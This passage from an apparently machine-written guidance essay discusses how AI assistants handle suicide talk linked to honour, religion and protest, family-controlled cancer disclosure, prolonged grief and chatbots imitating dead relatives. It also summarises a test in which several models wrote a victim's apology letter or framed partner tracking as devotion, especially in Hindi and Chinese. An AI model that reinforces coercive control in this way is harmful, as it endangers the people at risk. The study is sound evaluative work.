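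The third is a man in Dhaka with mouth cancer that his doctors can no longer treat. The assistant tells him that no doctor there can legally help him die and that a relative who did so could go to prison. It doesn't lecture him or assume he is mentally ill. It asks what has become unbearable and whether he is thinking of ending his life himself. If pain has become unbearable, it can help him find a palliative care service and work out what to ask about stronger pain relief. If he is afraid of dying on a ventilator, it can help him tell his doctors and family which treatments he does not want. If he asks about Switzerland, it can describe the assessment, the cost and the difficulty of travelling when he is so ill. If he then asks how many of his tablets would kill him, the assistant should refuse, tell him why, and ask who could keep the tablets and bring him each dose.

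## Handling honour, religious and protest deaths

Assisted-dying laws allow a death only after doctors have assessed the patient. A family, a religion or a political movement can also hold that a death is right, and often nobody checks whether the person wants to die or is giving in to pressure.

### What an honour culture is

The anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers defined honour in 1965 as a person's value "in his own eyes, but also in the eyes of his society". The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen built on such work to explain violence in the American South (Uskul, Cross and colleagues, 2024). In an honour culture, people have to defend their reputation because others can take it away. Researchers contrast this with a dignity culture, in which each person's worth is supposed to be inherent. Nisbett and Cohen traced southern honour to settlers who kept herds. Their animals were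 easy to steal and the law was far away, so a reputation for hitting back protected them.

*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reported three experiments on white male students at the University of Michigan. An actor bumped into each student and swore at him. Students from the North were relatively unaffected, while those from the South had a greater rise in stress hormones and were more ready to respond aggressively.

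In many honour cultures a family's reputation depends partly on the sexual conduct of its women, so one woman's behaviour can shame all her relatives. But honour also covers hospitality, honesty and keeping promises, and most people who care about it never threaten anyone. An assistant should not treat the word "honour" as a warning sign.

### Honour and suicide

Lindsey Osterman and Ryan Brown applied the theory to suicide in 2011. They classed American states as honour states (in the South and West) or non-honour states and compared their suicide rates from 1999 to 2007. Among white men, the average rate was 25.9 per 100,000 in honour states and 18.8 elsewhere. Among white women, the rates were 6.4 and 4.3. The gap for white men narrowed only slightly after the researchers adjusted for temperature, economic deprivation, collectivism, gun ownership and access to medical care. Black men also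 had a higher rate in honour states, but Black women did not.

State averages cannot show that the people who died cared about honour. The two-way split is also crude because it groups Oregon with Alabama. In *Beyond the Dichotomy*, Lopez et al. (2024) replaced it with a continuous score for each state.

Later studies confirmed the link but disagreed about the reason for it. Osterman and Brown had found more depression and fewer antidepressant prescriptions in honour states. Crowder and Kemmelmeier (2014), in *Untreated Depression Predicts Higher Suicide Rates in U.S. Honor Cultures*, repeated the analysis with more years of data and found that low prescribing helped explain the higher suicide rates, but the level of depression did not. Dolan (2025), in *New study links honor cultures to higher rates of depression, suicidal thoughts*, reports that a newer study by Bock and colleagues again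 pointed to depression. In its survey of more than 4,200 adults in California and Louisiana, those who more strongly endorsed honour values reported more depression and suicidal thoughts. The effects were modest, and Bock warns against reading them as causal.

Believing that one has lost honour may be more dangerous than valuing it. Bock and Brown (2019), in *Burdens of Honor*, surveyed 201 American men aged 44 to 77. Those who believed in honour but felt they fell short of it were more likely to feel they did not belong. *Perceived reputation moderates the link between honor concerns and depressive symptoms* followed 305 people over time and found that concern with honour predicted later depression only among those who thought their reputation was poor.

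Evidence from outside the United States is thinner and concerns women more often. *The role of honour in interpersonal, intrapersonal and intergroup processes* cites a review of suicide attempts by Turkish women in Turkey and Europe, where accusations about virginity were among the common reasons for the attempts. *Suicide and suicidal behavior in the gulf cooperation council countries* reports that real or expected family dishonour can lead to suicidal thoughts and attempts, particularly among women, and that people may see suicide as a way to restore a reputation.

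The American gap is only about seven extra deaths a year per 100,000 white men, so an assistant can infer little about a user's risk from his living in Wyoming.

### Forced suicide and honour killing

A person who talks of dying for honour may have been ordered to kill themselves. In 2006 Derya, a 17-year-old from the region around Batman in south-eastern Turkey, told the *New York Times* that she had fallen in love with a boy at school and that her uncle had then texted her to kill herself and clean the family's shame, or her relatives would kill her first. She came to believe she had no right to live, attempted suicide and survived. Turkey had recently increased the sentences for honour killings, and campaigners suspected that families were forcing women to kill themselves so that no relative would go to prison. Yakin Ertürk, then the United Nations investigator on violence against women,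 visited the region that year and concluded that some deaths recorded as suicides were probably forced suicides or disguised murders.

Such deaths distort the official figures. Pakistan had at least 470 honour killings in 2025, according to police figures in IANS's *Deeply entrenched patriarchal mindset fuels ‘honour killings’ in Pakistan* (2026). Geo News' *HRCP highlights growing challenges to free speech, rule of law* gives the same number for women alone and attributes it to the Human Rights Commission of Pakistan. In the district of Swat, police recorded 117 victims after 2018, while a local charity counted 201, including 21 men, according to IANS's *201 honour killings in Pakistan's Swat since 2018* (2026). Neither Swat count is likely to include every killing that a family passed off as suicide.

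India has about six times Pakistan's population, but its national crime bureau recorded only 540 honour killings from 2014 onwards, according to *Need for legislation to control crimes/killings in the name of honour* by the Indian MP Ravi Kumar. He considers the low figure a sign of underreporting. A comparison of the two countries' figures therefore reflects differences in police recording more than differences in danger.

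British figures cover a much wider range of conduct. The Home Office's *Statistics on so called 'honour-based' abuse offences, England and Wales* (2025) counts 2,949 offences in the year to March 2025. Controlling or coercive behaviour made up 22 per cent of them, and 125 were forced marriages. Recorded offences rose by 7 per cent, but the charity Karma Nirvana attributes much of the rise to a new police computer system in London. The charity's helpline supported 3,079 cases in 2024/25, the most in its history.

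The official British definition of honour-based abuse includes threats, intimidation and emotional abuse meant to defend a family's or community's honour. A developer can use this definition to train a safety classifier, because one trained to detect only physical violence would miss a brother who confiscates his sister's phone and tells her she deserves to die.

### Three kinds of danger

A user who writes "I have shamed my family and I should be dead" may be expressing their own despair or repeating a threat from someone else. The assistant can ask, "Is that what you think, or has somebody told you so?" The table gives a first reply to each of three clearer, invented messages.

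| Message | First reply | What the assistant should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| "I lost the ranch my grandfather built. The decent thing now is to die." | "I'm sorry. That is a heavy loss to carry. Are you thinking of killing yourself?" | Agreeing that his death would repair anything, or ridiculing his idea of honour |
| "My uncle says I must kill myself or they will do it for me." | "Nobody has the right to demand that. Are you in danger right now? Can anyone see what you write?" | Sending her to her parents, to an elder or to family mediation |
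| "My sister has disgraced us. My cousins say I have to deal with her." | "Are you thinking of hurting her? Is she with you now? Whatever she has done, please don't harm her." | Helping him to find her, watch her or persuade her to come home |

The assistant should ask the rancher the usual questions about a plan and means, and encourage him to contact someone he trusts. It can take his values seriously by asking what he thinks his family would say they need from him. It should be careful with appeals to duty, because a man who already believes he has failed his family may hear them as another accusation. If he refuses to see a doctor because he thinks doing so is weak, the assistant can suggest that he first see one about his sleep. Crowder and Kemmelmeier's results make treatment a sensible aim, but nobody has tested whether an assistant can persuade such a man to seek it.

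For a woman at risk of an honour killing, advice to talk to her family could be fatal. *Of trust and betrayal* (Hafeez, 2026) describes Gulan Bharo, a 24-year-old mother in the Pakistani province of Sindh whose husband had tried to kill her. She told a court he was a danger to her. In her last recorded statement, she said she expected to be killed but was going back to him "for the sake of my father's honour" instead of going to a shelter. She died soon afterwards in what Hafeez calls an honour killing. An assistant told only of her decision might have praised her loyalty or respected her choice without asking what she was afraid of.

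Banaz Mahmod, a 20-year-old Londoner, told police several times that her relatives meant to kill her. After she escaped from her father on New Year's Eve 2005, an officer dismissed her account as made up. She went back to her family's home, and relatives and their associates murdered her the following month. British guidance on forced marriage now warns professionals that they may have only one chance to speak to a victim. It also tells them not to attempt mediation, because relatives may use the meeting to find or punish her.

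The assistant should therefore keep its first reply short and find out whether she can write safely. If she can, it should help her contact a specialist service, a shelter or the emergency number, and work out when she could leave without her relatives noticing. Before it recommends the police, it should ask whether she trusts them, because in some places officers may return her to her family. She may also be suicidal, as Derya was, so it must ask about that.

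Relatives can also misuse an assistant. Anyone who wants to disguise a killing as suicide could use a convincing farewell letter, so the assistant should refuse to write a suicide note in another person's name.

The man whose cousins want him to punish his sister may also be under threat. If he is hesitating, the assistant can ask what they will do if he refuses, and urge him to leave the house and put any weapon out of reach. If his sister is in immediate danger, he or someone else should call the emergency services. The assistant should not tell him which shelters take women from his city, even if he says he wants to apologise to her. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to another person, though it was not then referring cases of self-harm. A developer that makes such referrals needs reviewers who can recognise a threat phrased as a duty to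 clean the family's name.

### The closest test of current models

No published test appears to compare how current models handle honour-based violence or honour-related suicide in several languages. The closest test, *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), is about control by a partner. The researchers wrote a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She blames herself for objecting and asks for help with a letter that apologises and promises to obey him. They sent versions of the message to seven models in nine languages and scored 3,528 replies.

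GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in every language. The other five models declined 70 per cent of the time in English, 36 per cent in Hindi and 20 per cent in Chinese. DeepSeek's model declined 84 per cent of the time in English but only 2 per cent in Chinese. The five models repeated the woman's self-blame or described the tracking as devotion in 49 per cent of Hindi and Chinese replies, compared with 10 per cent of English ones. Human coders did not separately check that measure.

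In some languages, the boyfriend's reason for wanting to track her affected how often the five models identified the tracking as control. In Hindi, they did so 83 per cent of the time when he said he wanted to protect her, but 40 per cent of the time when the message mentioned that a former girlfriend had cheated on him. A father's grief over his daughter's conduct might likewise make a model less likely to identify control.

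These results do not show how a model would respond to a death threat. Each test was a single scripted message, and none mentioned suicide or a family's honour. But a developer could easily adapt the design. For example, they could have the woman ask for help with a message promising her brothers that she will come home, and score whether the assistant asks what they will do when she arrives.

### Jain fasting to death

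Some Jains take a vow called sallekhana or santhara, in which they gradually give up food and then water until they die. Jainism is an Indian religion that teaches strict non-violence, and its classical texts allow the vow in old age, incurable illness, famine or similar calamity. Defenders say it differs from suicide because the person acts calmly, with a teacher's permission, and is trying to let go of attachment. Wishing for death is one of the faults that can spoil the vow.

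Jain texts contrast a wise person's death with a "fool's death", which includes several kinds of suicide driven by passion. A Jain can therefore object on religious grounds to a fast begun in despair or under pressure from relatives. Consent became a public issue in 2025, after parents in Indore had their three-year-old daughter, who had a brain tumour, take the vow shortly before she died.

In August 2015 the High Court of Rajasthan ruled that santhara, the Jain vow of fasting to death, was attempted suicide and that those who supported it could be guilty of abetment. It held that Jains had not shown the vow to be an essential part of their religion. Jains protested in large numbers, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling the same month. India has since dropped its general offence of attempted suicide but kept the offence of abetment. An assistant asked about the law should check whether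 the Supreme Court has given a final judgment.

If an 86-year-old with failing kidneys says that her teacher has approved her vow of santhara, the Jain fast to death, the assistant should not tell her that she is mentally ill. It can explain the teaching and ask her privately whether anyone is pressuring her. As with other patients who stop eating and drinking, it should urge her to involve a doctor and should not guide her through the fast. If a healthy student cites religious texts on santhara after failing an exam, the assistant should respond as it would to any other suicidal person. Those texts do not support santhara in his case.

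### Suicide to take responsibility in Japan

Seppuku was a ritual suicide by which samurai could protest, atone for an offence or avoid capture. Rulers also imposed it as execution, so many of these deaths were not free choices. The government abolished it as a punishment in 1873, but the idea that a person can answer for a failure by dying has lasted. After the agriculture minister Toshikatsu Matsuoka killed himself during an expenses scandal in 2007, Shintaro Ishihara, then governor of Tokyo, called him a true samurai.

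Japanese people have criticised honourable suicide for centuries. The shogunate banned samurai from following their lords into death in 1663. Even Inazo Nitobe, whose book *Bushido* (1900) explained seppuku sympathetically to foreigners, wrote that it was cowardly for a samurai to seek death too readily. In 2000 Japan's Supreme Court held the advertising company Dentsu liable for the suicide of an overworked young employee. Suicide also prevents an official from explaining to investigators what went wrong.

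### Widow-burning

Sati is the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. It was never common among Hindus as a whole. The British banned it in Bengal in 1829, after a campaign in which the Hindu reformer Ram Mohan Roy argued from scripture that it was better for a widow to live austerely than to die on the pyre.

Roop Kanwar, aged 18, died on her husband's pyre in Rajasthan in 1987. Her defenders, many from her own Rajput community, said she had chosen to die out of devotion, and a huge crowd attended a ceremony in her honour. Others said her in-laws had forced her. The Hindu monk Swami Agnivesh led a march against sati and called for a debate with a senior religious leader who had defended it. Courts acquitted the people accused of murdering her and, in 2024, eight people accused of glorifying her death. The conflicting accounts show how hard it is to establish afterwards whether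 someone consented, even when many people witnessed the death.

India responded in 1987 with a law that also makes it a crime to support or justify sati. An assistant in India can still report what defenders believe, but it should attribute the belief to them and include the reformers' arguments against the practice.

### Self-immolation as protest

The Buddhist monk Thich Quang Duc burned himself to death in Saigon in 1963 to protest against the South Vietnamese government's treatment of Buddhists. Another Vietnamese monk, Thich Nhat Hanh, told Martin Luther King that this was not suicide in essence, because Quang Duc wanted to awaken others and did not act from despair. Defenders can also cite the *Lotus Sutra*, in which a holy being burns his body as an offering. But the seventh-century Chinese monk Yijing argued that monastic rules forbade such acts.

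More than 150 Tibetans have set themselves on fire since 2009, most in protest at Chinese rule. Many Tibetans honour them as martyrs. The Karmapa, a senior Tibetan religious leader, praised their courage in 2011 but asked others to stop, and the writer Tsering Woeser joined a similar appeal the next year.

A protester may believe that his death will change history, as Mohamed Bouazizi's did when it set off the Tunisian revolution in 2010. The sociologist Michael Biggs collected more than 500 cases from 1963 to 2002, and few had any comparable effect. Such deaths more predictably lead to imitation. Tunisian researchers found that suicides by burning roughly tripled in the five years after the revolution. Al-Azhar, the Sunni Muslim institution in Cairo, responded to copycat cases in early 2011 by declaring that Islam forbids suicide even as a protest.

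If a user says his death would finally make the government listen, the assistant can take the injustice seriously without judging whether the cause is worth a life. It should ask when he means to act and who is with him. It should also offer to help him make his case without dying, but it should not draft his last statement.

### Explaining a practice to a student and to someone at risk

Suppose two people ask, "Why did samurai think it was honourable to die for a mistake?" One is a pupil in Leeds with an essay due, and the other is a manager in Osaka who adds that he signed the accounts that ruined his clients.

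The pupil should get a full answer. The assistant can explain loyalty, courage and the wish to spare one's family, point out that many samurai had no choice, and include the Japanese critics' views. It does not need to condemn the practice or add a helpline number.

The assistant could write to the manager, "Some samurai believed it settled a debt, and others in Japan disagreed. Are you thinking of killing yourself because of the accounts?" If he says yes, the assistant should leave the history for later and follow the steps for anyone at risk. It can also point out that his clients may need him to explain what happened to their money. If he asks whether people would admire him for dying, it should admit that some might, because he would notice a lie. It should then say that it does not want him to die and ask who could be with him tonight.

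The facts in the two answers agree, but a respectful account can sound like permission to someone looking for it. The assistant should therefore attribute the belief to the people who hold it and never apply it to the user. Some believers may find this condescending, since the assistant will describe their ideal but will not tell them they have met it. But by the tradition's own rules, a Jain is supposed to take the vow with the permission of a teacher who knows her, and an assistant that has read a few messages cannot give that permission.

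## Helping with terminal illness and grief

An assistant may hear first from a relative who knows the diagnosis, then from the patient, who doesn't, and months later from the people grieving. Societies disagree about whether to tell people they are dying and about how survivors should mourn.

### Who learns of a terminal diagnosis

In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues surveyed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They described a patient with incurable cancer and asked what the doctor should say and who should decide about life support.

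| Share who agreed | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that they will probably die | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| The patient should make the decision about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

At least 90 per cent of every group wanted the doctor to tell the family. Most Korean Americans (57 per cent) also wanted the family to decide about life support.

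Ethnicity predicted these answers better than income, education or age, but it was a poor guide to any one person. A doctor who assumed that elderly Korean Americans opposed telling patients their diagnosis would have misjudged almost half of them. Among Mexican Americans, 83 per cent of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers favoured telling the patient, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. The participants were elderly and urban, and were not randomly selected.

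People may also want something different for themselves from what they think is right in general. *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* (2015), which includes a follow-up interview with a 79-year-old Korean American, reports that the Korean Americans surveyed favoured life support in general but did not want it for themselves. They expected relatives to shield a sick person from the diagnosis and do everything to keep them alive. A daughter who follows that custom could choose a treatment her father would have refused.

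### How practice has changed

Concealing cancer was once normal in the United States too. In 1961, 90 per cent of American doctors in one survey did not tell patients they had cancer, and by 1979, 97 per cent made it their policy to tell them.

Japan changed later, and its doctors routinely withheld such diagnoses until the 1980s, according to *Cultural context in medical ethics*. An older government study cited in *Psychological process from hospitalization to death among uninformed terminal liver cancer patients* found that only 46 per cent of terminally ill cancer patients had learned their diagnosis. *Impact of Diagnosis Nondisclosure on Quality of Dying in Cancer Patients* (Hiratsuka, Nakazawa and colleagues, 2025) put the share at 90.6 per cent, based on 46,672 replies from bereaved families. Disclosure of prognosis has been slower to change, and *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and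 prognosis* describes many cases in which Japanese doctors still concealed the prognosis.

In China, families still control much of what patients learn. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing. About 70 per cent supported telling patients directly, but 72 per cent left the decision to relatives. In a pooled analysis of Chinese studies, about 90 per cent of patients wanted to know their diagnosis and 50 per cent of relatives chose to hide it. According to *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice*, some doctors have begun to advise families to tell the patient everything, but they usually give way if the family insists on silence.

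Saudi opinion now strongly favours disclosing the diagnosis. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* (Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 737 people in Jeddah between 2019 and 2021, and 90.5 per cent thought the patient should know she had cancer. Far fewer thought she should hear a poor prognosis: 36 per cent of the group labelled as patients, 25 per cent of the public and 7 per cent of clinicians. The patient group also included relatives, who seem to have outnumbered the patients by about three to two, so the survey can't show what the patients alone wanted. How far Saudi practice has changed is also unclear, because *Examining Saudi Physicians’ Approaches to Communicate Bad News and Bridging Generational Gaps* gives both 16 and 69 per cent as the share of patients in a 1984 survey who knew their diagnosis.

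A model that learned from older texts may be out of date about customs, as it may be about assisted-dying laws. For example, it may describe hiding a diagnosis from the patient as the Japanese custom.

### The right to know and the right not to know

The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles people to any information collected about their health and protects their wish not to receive it. These rights conflict less than they seem to, because both belong to the patient. A mother makes her own choice when she asks the doctors to talk to her son, but not when he decides she shouldn't be told without asking her.

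Defenders of family-led decisions reply that this reasoning assumes a patient who thinks of herself as separate from her family. Blackhall's group cites an Italian oncologist who described autonomy as isolating and burdensome for people too ill to use it. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* reports that some scholars in China argue from Confucian ideas of mutual dependence that doctors should respect the family's judgement, while others point out that Confucianism also values truthfulness.

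Hiding a diagnosis from a patient often fails. *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis* summarises a Chinese study of patients with cancers of the mouth and face. Of the 97 who knew their diagnosis, 60 had worked it out from medical records, their relatives' behaviour or other clues. Some patients then pretend not to know, to protect relatives who are also trying to protect them. This makes it hard for them to discuss pain, money or where the patient wants to die.

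The evidence that knowing about their illness harms patients is weak. *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia* concludes that telling patients may not reduce their quality of life. In Hiratsuka's study, families of patients who knew rated the quality of dying higher on 14 of 18 measures and the quality of care higher on every measure. But the ratings came from relatives rather than patients, and families that talk openly may differ from other families in ways the researchers could not match for. A Chinese study, *Knowledge of a cancer diagnosis is a protective factor*, links knowledge to longer survival in breast cancer. It lacked data on income, education and details of treatment, any of which could explain the link.

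Blackhall and colleagues recommend asking patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions themselves, or prefer their families to do so. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman called a similar approach "offering truth". Asking can itself suggest bad news, since few people would ask about a harmless cyst. Asking before the test results arrive reduces that problem. One relative in Hu's study asked her mother whether she could accept it if she might not have long to live. The mother joked that the earth would otherwise be too crowded, and the relative then told her the diagnosis step by step.

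Patients sometimes hide a diagnosis too. More than half of the young Arab adults with cancer interviewed for *A Minority Within a Minority*, a study in East Jerusalem, had hidden theirs, often to avoid pity. An assistant should therefore not assume that a patient's relatives know, or press the patient to tell them.

### A son asks for a translation without the word "cancer"

Suppose a man in Manchester uploads his mother's oncology report. She reads only Chinese, and he asks the assistant to translate it for her and leave out the word "cancer".

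The assistant could do that, and he would be relieved. His mother might be too. But she would mistake an altered document for her medical record and might agree to treatment because of it. Relatives in Hu's study described chemotherapy as medicine to help the body recover. A patient who believes that may ignore a fever, which during chemotherapy can be an emergency.

Refusing outright would keep the assistant honest, but it would do little to help the mother. Her son could delete the word himself in a minute, and he would lose the chance to talk the problem over.

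A complete translation of the report would give the son the facts he needs to look after his mother. The assistant would have written nothing false, although the son could still alter the text before she saw it. The report is also her private record, so the assistant should ask whether she knows he has it.

The assistant could also write her a short summary in gentler language: "The doctors found a serious growth that needs treatment. This is only a summary. You can ask them about anything you want to know." This is true and makes clear that there is more to learn. However, the second sentence may worry her, and her son may cut it.

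Before choosing, the assistant should ask, "Has your mother ever said how much she wants to know about her health?" If she has left such matters to him, it can give him the full translation and offer the summary for her. If nobody has asked her, it can help him ask, for example, "Would you like to hear what the doctors say, or shall I deal with them for you?" Whatever the family's custom, it should not produce an incomplete document that looks complete. *Disclosing the Truth* warns that relatives who interpret may filter what they pass on, so the assistant can also suggest that he ask the hospital for a professional interpreter.

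If the mother herself later pastes in the report and asks whether she has cancer, the assistant should not keep her son's secret. Kawagoe, a doctor quoted in The Japan Times' *Japan's take on the issue of diagnosis* (2005), tells families first and respects a request for silence, but does not lie to a patient who asks. The assistant can ask whether she wants the answer now and whether she would like someone with her, and then tell her what the report says. It should ask separately before estimating how long she may live. *Preferences of the Saudi Population in Breaking Bad Medical News* (Basheikh, 2021) found that about 82 per cent of 500 people at a Saudi hospital said they would want to know if they had an incurable disease, but a sizeable minority might not.

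### When doctors diagnose prolonged grief

The two main diagnostic manuals now include prolonged grief disorder, which is grief that lasts longer and is more disabling than the person's culture expects. *The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* (Nafarieh, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the criteria in ICD-11, the WHO's classification of diseases. The American Psychiatric Association added its own version in 2022, when it revised its manual as DSM-5-TR.

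| Criterion | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the death | At least six months, and longer where custom expects it | At least 12 months for adults and six for children |
| Core symptom | Persistent longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them | The same, nearly every day for the past month |
| Other symptoms | Intense emotional pain, such as guilt, anger or numbness, with no minimum number of symptoms | At least three of eight, such as disbelief, numbness or intense loneliness |
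| Effect on life | Significant impairment at home, at work or elsewhere | Significant distress or impairment |
| Culture | Grief clearly exceeds social, cultural or religious norms | Grief clearly exceeds social, cultural or religious norms |

The widow in Cairo lost her husband fourteen months ago, so she has passed both minimum periods. Her daily tears are not enough to establish the disorder, and a clinician would also need to know whether longing dominates her days, whether she can manage her life, and what the people around her consider normal.

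The cultural criterion is the hardest to apply. *The Cultural Supplement* points out that ICD-11 does not clearly explain how to judge whether grief exceeds a culture's norms. Nafarieh and colleagues examined 81 methods of applying the ICD-11 definition, and only eight explicitly included the cultural criterion.

Estimates of how common the disorder is therefore vary widely. In national samples from Spain and Ukraine, between 9.9 and 11.4 per cent of people met the ICD-11 criteria. Estimates for Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 2.6 to 4.6 per cent, but those studies required more symptoms and did not take culture into account. Because the criteria differed, the higher figure for Spain does not necessarily mean that Spaniards grieve more than Kenyans. Ukraine was also at war, which may have raised its figure. Nafarieh's group found no national samples from Asia, the Americas or Egypt.

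Estimates of prolonged grief disorder among bereaved adults under the standard criteria ranged from 1.5 to 15.3 per cent, with a median of 6.9. Rates also vary with the diagnostic manual used. A German survey cited in *Somatic symptom distress and ICD-11 prolonged grief in a large intercultural sample* found the disorder in 3.3 or 4.2 per cent of bereaved people, depending on whether researchers used ICD-11 or DSM-5-TR. The newest figures, from Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic*, are disputed. The team set out to pool only studies that used tools designed for the two manuals, but Eisma (2026) argues in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence* that they did not keep to that rule, and urges caution about the results.

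Critics of the diagnosis argue that it turns a normal response to loss into an illness, and some fear that it will draw money away from people with severe mental disorders. There is evidence for part of their case. In one group, the rate fell from 20.9 to 2.5 per cent over 48 months, so many people who look ill early on may recover without treatment. Supporters reply that the alarming rates come from high-risk groups, such as bereaved parents, and that a diagnosis helps the minority who remain disabled by grief to get care. Some of that care works. In a 2016 American trial by Shear and colleagues, about 83 per cent of patients improved substantially with a therapy designed for grief, compared with 55 per cent of those who took only a placebo.

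Both arguments are reasons for an assistant not to diagnose a mourner from a chat. Telling the widow that she has a disorder would be as wrong as telling her that nobody can help with grief. If she says she cannot live as she wants to, the assistant can mention that treatment exists.

### How communities expect people to mourn

In a 1988 article, the anthropologist Unni Wikan compared bereavement in two Muslim communities. In poor districts of Cairo, she found that people expected a bereaved mother to suffer openly and at length, and that others wept with her. In Bali, Muslims as well as Hindus tried to stay composed and even cheerful, because they believed that sadness weakened the mourner and could harm other people. Friends joked with a grieving girl to help her, which a visitor from Cairo might have thought heartless.

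Both communities were Muslim, so an assistant could not infer from a mourner's religion whether she expects others to cry with her or to help her hold back her tears. Wikan's fieldwork is also decades old, and Cairo is a city of millions, so an assistant can't rely on her account to judge whether the widow's tears are ordinary where she lives.

Some religions also set fixed periods of mourning. In Jewish practice, close relatives stay at home for seven days after the burial, a period called shiva. Lighter restrictions last until the thirtieth day, or for twelve months after the death of a parent. In Islam, mourning customarily lasts three days, but the Quran requires most widows to wait four months and ten days before remarrying. According to a well-known hadith, a report of the Prophet's words and deeds, Muhammad wept when his infant son died and said that the eye sheds tears and the heart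 grieves.

These periods govern conduct more than feeling. If the widow in Cairo is a Muslim, her waiting period ended months ago, and an assistant that treated it as the norm for grief would wrongly conclude that she has grieved too long. The assistant could mention the period if she asks about religious duties, but it should not judge her grief by it.

In Japan, many families keep a household altar where they offer food and incense to the dead and speak to them. Yamamoto and colleagues interviewed 20 widows in Tokyo in 1969 and found that most felt their husbands' presence. Western theory then owed much to Sigmund Freud, who had described mourning as gradually withdrawing attachment from the dead. In 1996 Dennis Klass, who had studied Japanese ancestor rites, and two colleagues proposed the theory of continuing bonds, which holds that people can keep a relationship with the dead and still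 live well. Later studies have not found that such bonds always help. Talking to a dead husband's photograph may comfort one widow but keep another from accepting his death.

### Whether showing grief helps

Many English-language advice columnists tell mourners to express their feelings, and an assistant trained on such text may repeat the advice whatever the user's culture. The evidence for it is weak. In 2002 Margaret Stroebe and colleagues reported two studies of bereaved people and found no sign that disclosing emotions sped up recovery.

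Bonanno and colleagues compared bereaved spouses and parents in the United States and China in 2005. Among the Americans, those who dwelt more on their grief early on did worse later, and so did those who deliberately avoided it. Neither habit had a clear effect among the Chinese. This suggests that a rule based on one country may not hold in another. The study does not show that talking about grief made people worse, because dwelling on a loss may be a symptom of severe grief as well as a cause.

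The assistant should follow the mourner's lead. If a Balinese man says he wants to keep smiling for his children, it can ask how he manages that and whether there is anyone he doesn't have to smile for. It should not tell him he is in denial.

### AI imitations of dead relatives

People have begun to use language models to imitate the dead by giving a model someone's messages, descriptions of their character or recordings of their voice. *His Girlfriend Died. Eight Years Later, An AI Version Of Her Replied* (Simon-Lawrence, 2026) describes one such user. In 2020, a South Korean television programme showed a mother meeting a virtual-reality version of her dead daughter. *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (Sixth Tone, 2026) reports that users of ordinary companion apps in China have recreated dead relatives with customised voices and personalities.

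Little is known about how chatbots affect grieving people. For a 2023 study, Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten bereaved people who had used them. The interviewees generally found the chatbots helpful, for example because they could say things they had left unsaid. Ten interviews are too few to show how often chatbots harm people, and those who had a bad experience may have been less likely to take part. There appears to be no large trial that follows users for years.

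Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) described hypothetical harms from AI imitations of dead people, including a company that makes a dead grandmother's imitation advertise products. They recommended getting the person's consent before death, restricting these services to adults and giving users a dignified way to end them. Consent matters because an imitation can attribute opinions to the dead person that they never held. One grandchild may also find the imitation comforting while another finds it unbearable.

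China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They ban virtual relatives for minors but not for adults, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the text. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* explains that an earlier draft would also have barred services from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The final version instead requires clear warnings and guidance for older users. Providers must tell all users that they are talking to an AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave freely. If a user is clearly in danger of suicide, the provider must intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact, but a human operator no longer has to take over, as the draft required.

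China's rules cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction and exclude ordinary question answering. That exclusion would be hard to apply to a general assistant that plays a user's dead husband every night. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules probably do not apply to providers based abroad.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent went further than the rules required. ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features of Doubao and Qianwen on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent had already removed its own. Long Văn (2026), in *"Hồi sinh" người chết bằng AI*, reports that users could no longer create imitations of dead relatives on the largest Chinese chatbots. ByteDance gave users three months to move their data to another app before deleting it, while Alibaba closed its service at once.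 For someone who had spoken to an imitation of his mother every evening, losing it could feel like a second bereavement. A developer that allows such imitations should plan how to end them before launching them.

Other governments have mostly required disclosure. From 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires chatbot providers to tell users that their products are not human, and several American states have passed similar laws, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. China also proposed rules on digital humans in April 2026 because people's names and images were being used without permission, according to CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026).

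Some religious objections to imitating the dead apply even with consent. The Book of Deuteronomy forbids consulting the dead, and the Catholic Catechism rejects conjuring them up. A believer might reply that a program that imitates a mother's letters does not contact her, and that nobody has to pretend it does. A Muslim might object that the program attributes words to someone who has gone to God, and a Buddhist might object that it feeds attachment. Someone who already speaks to his father at a household altar may see less of a problem, although the program, unlike the altar, replies.

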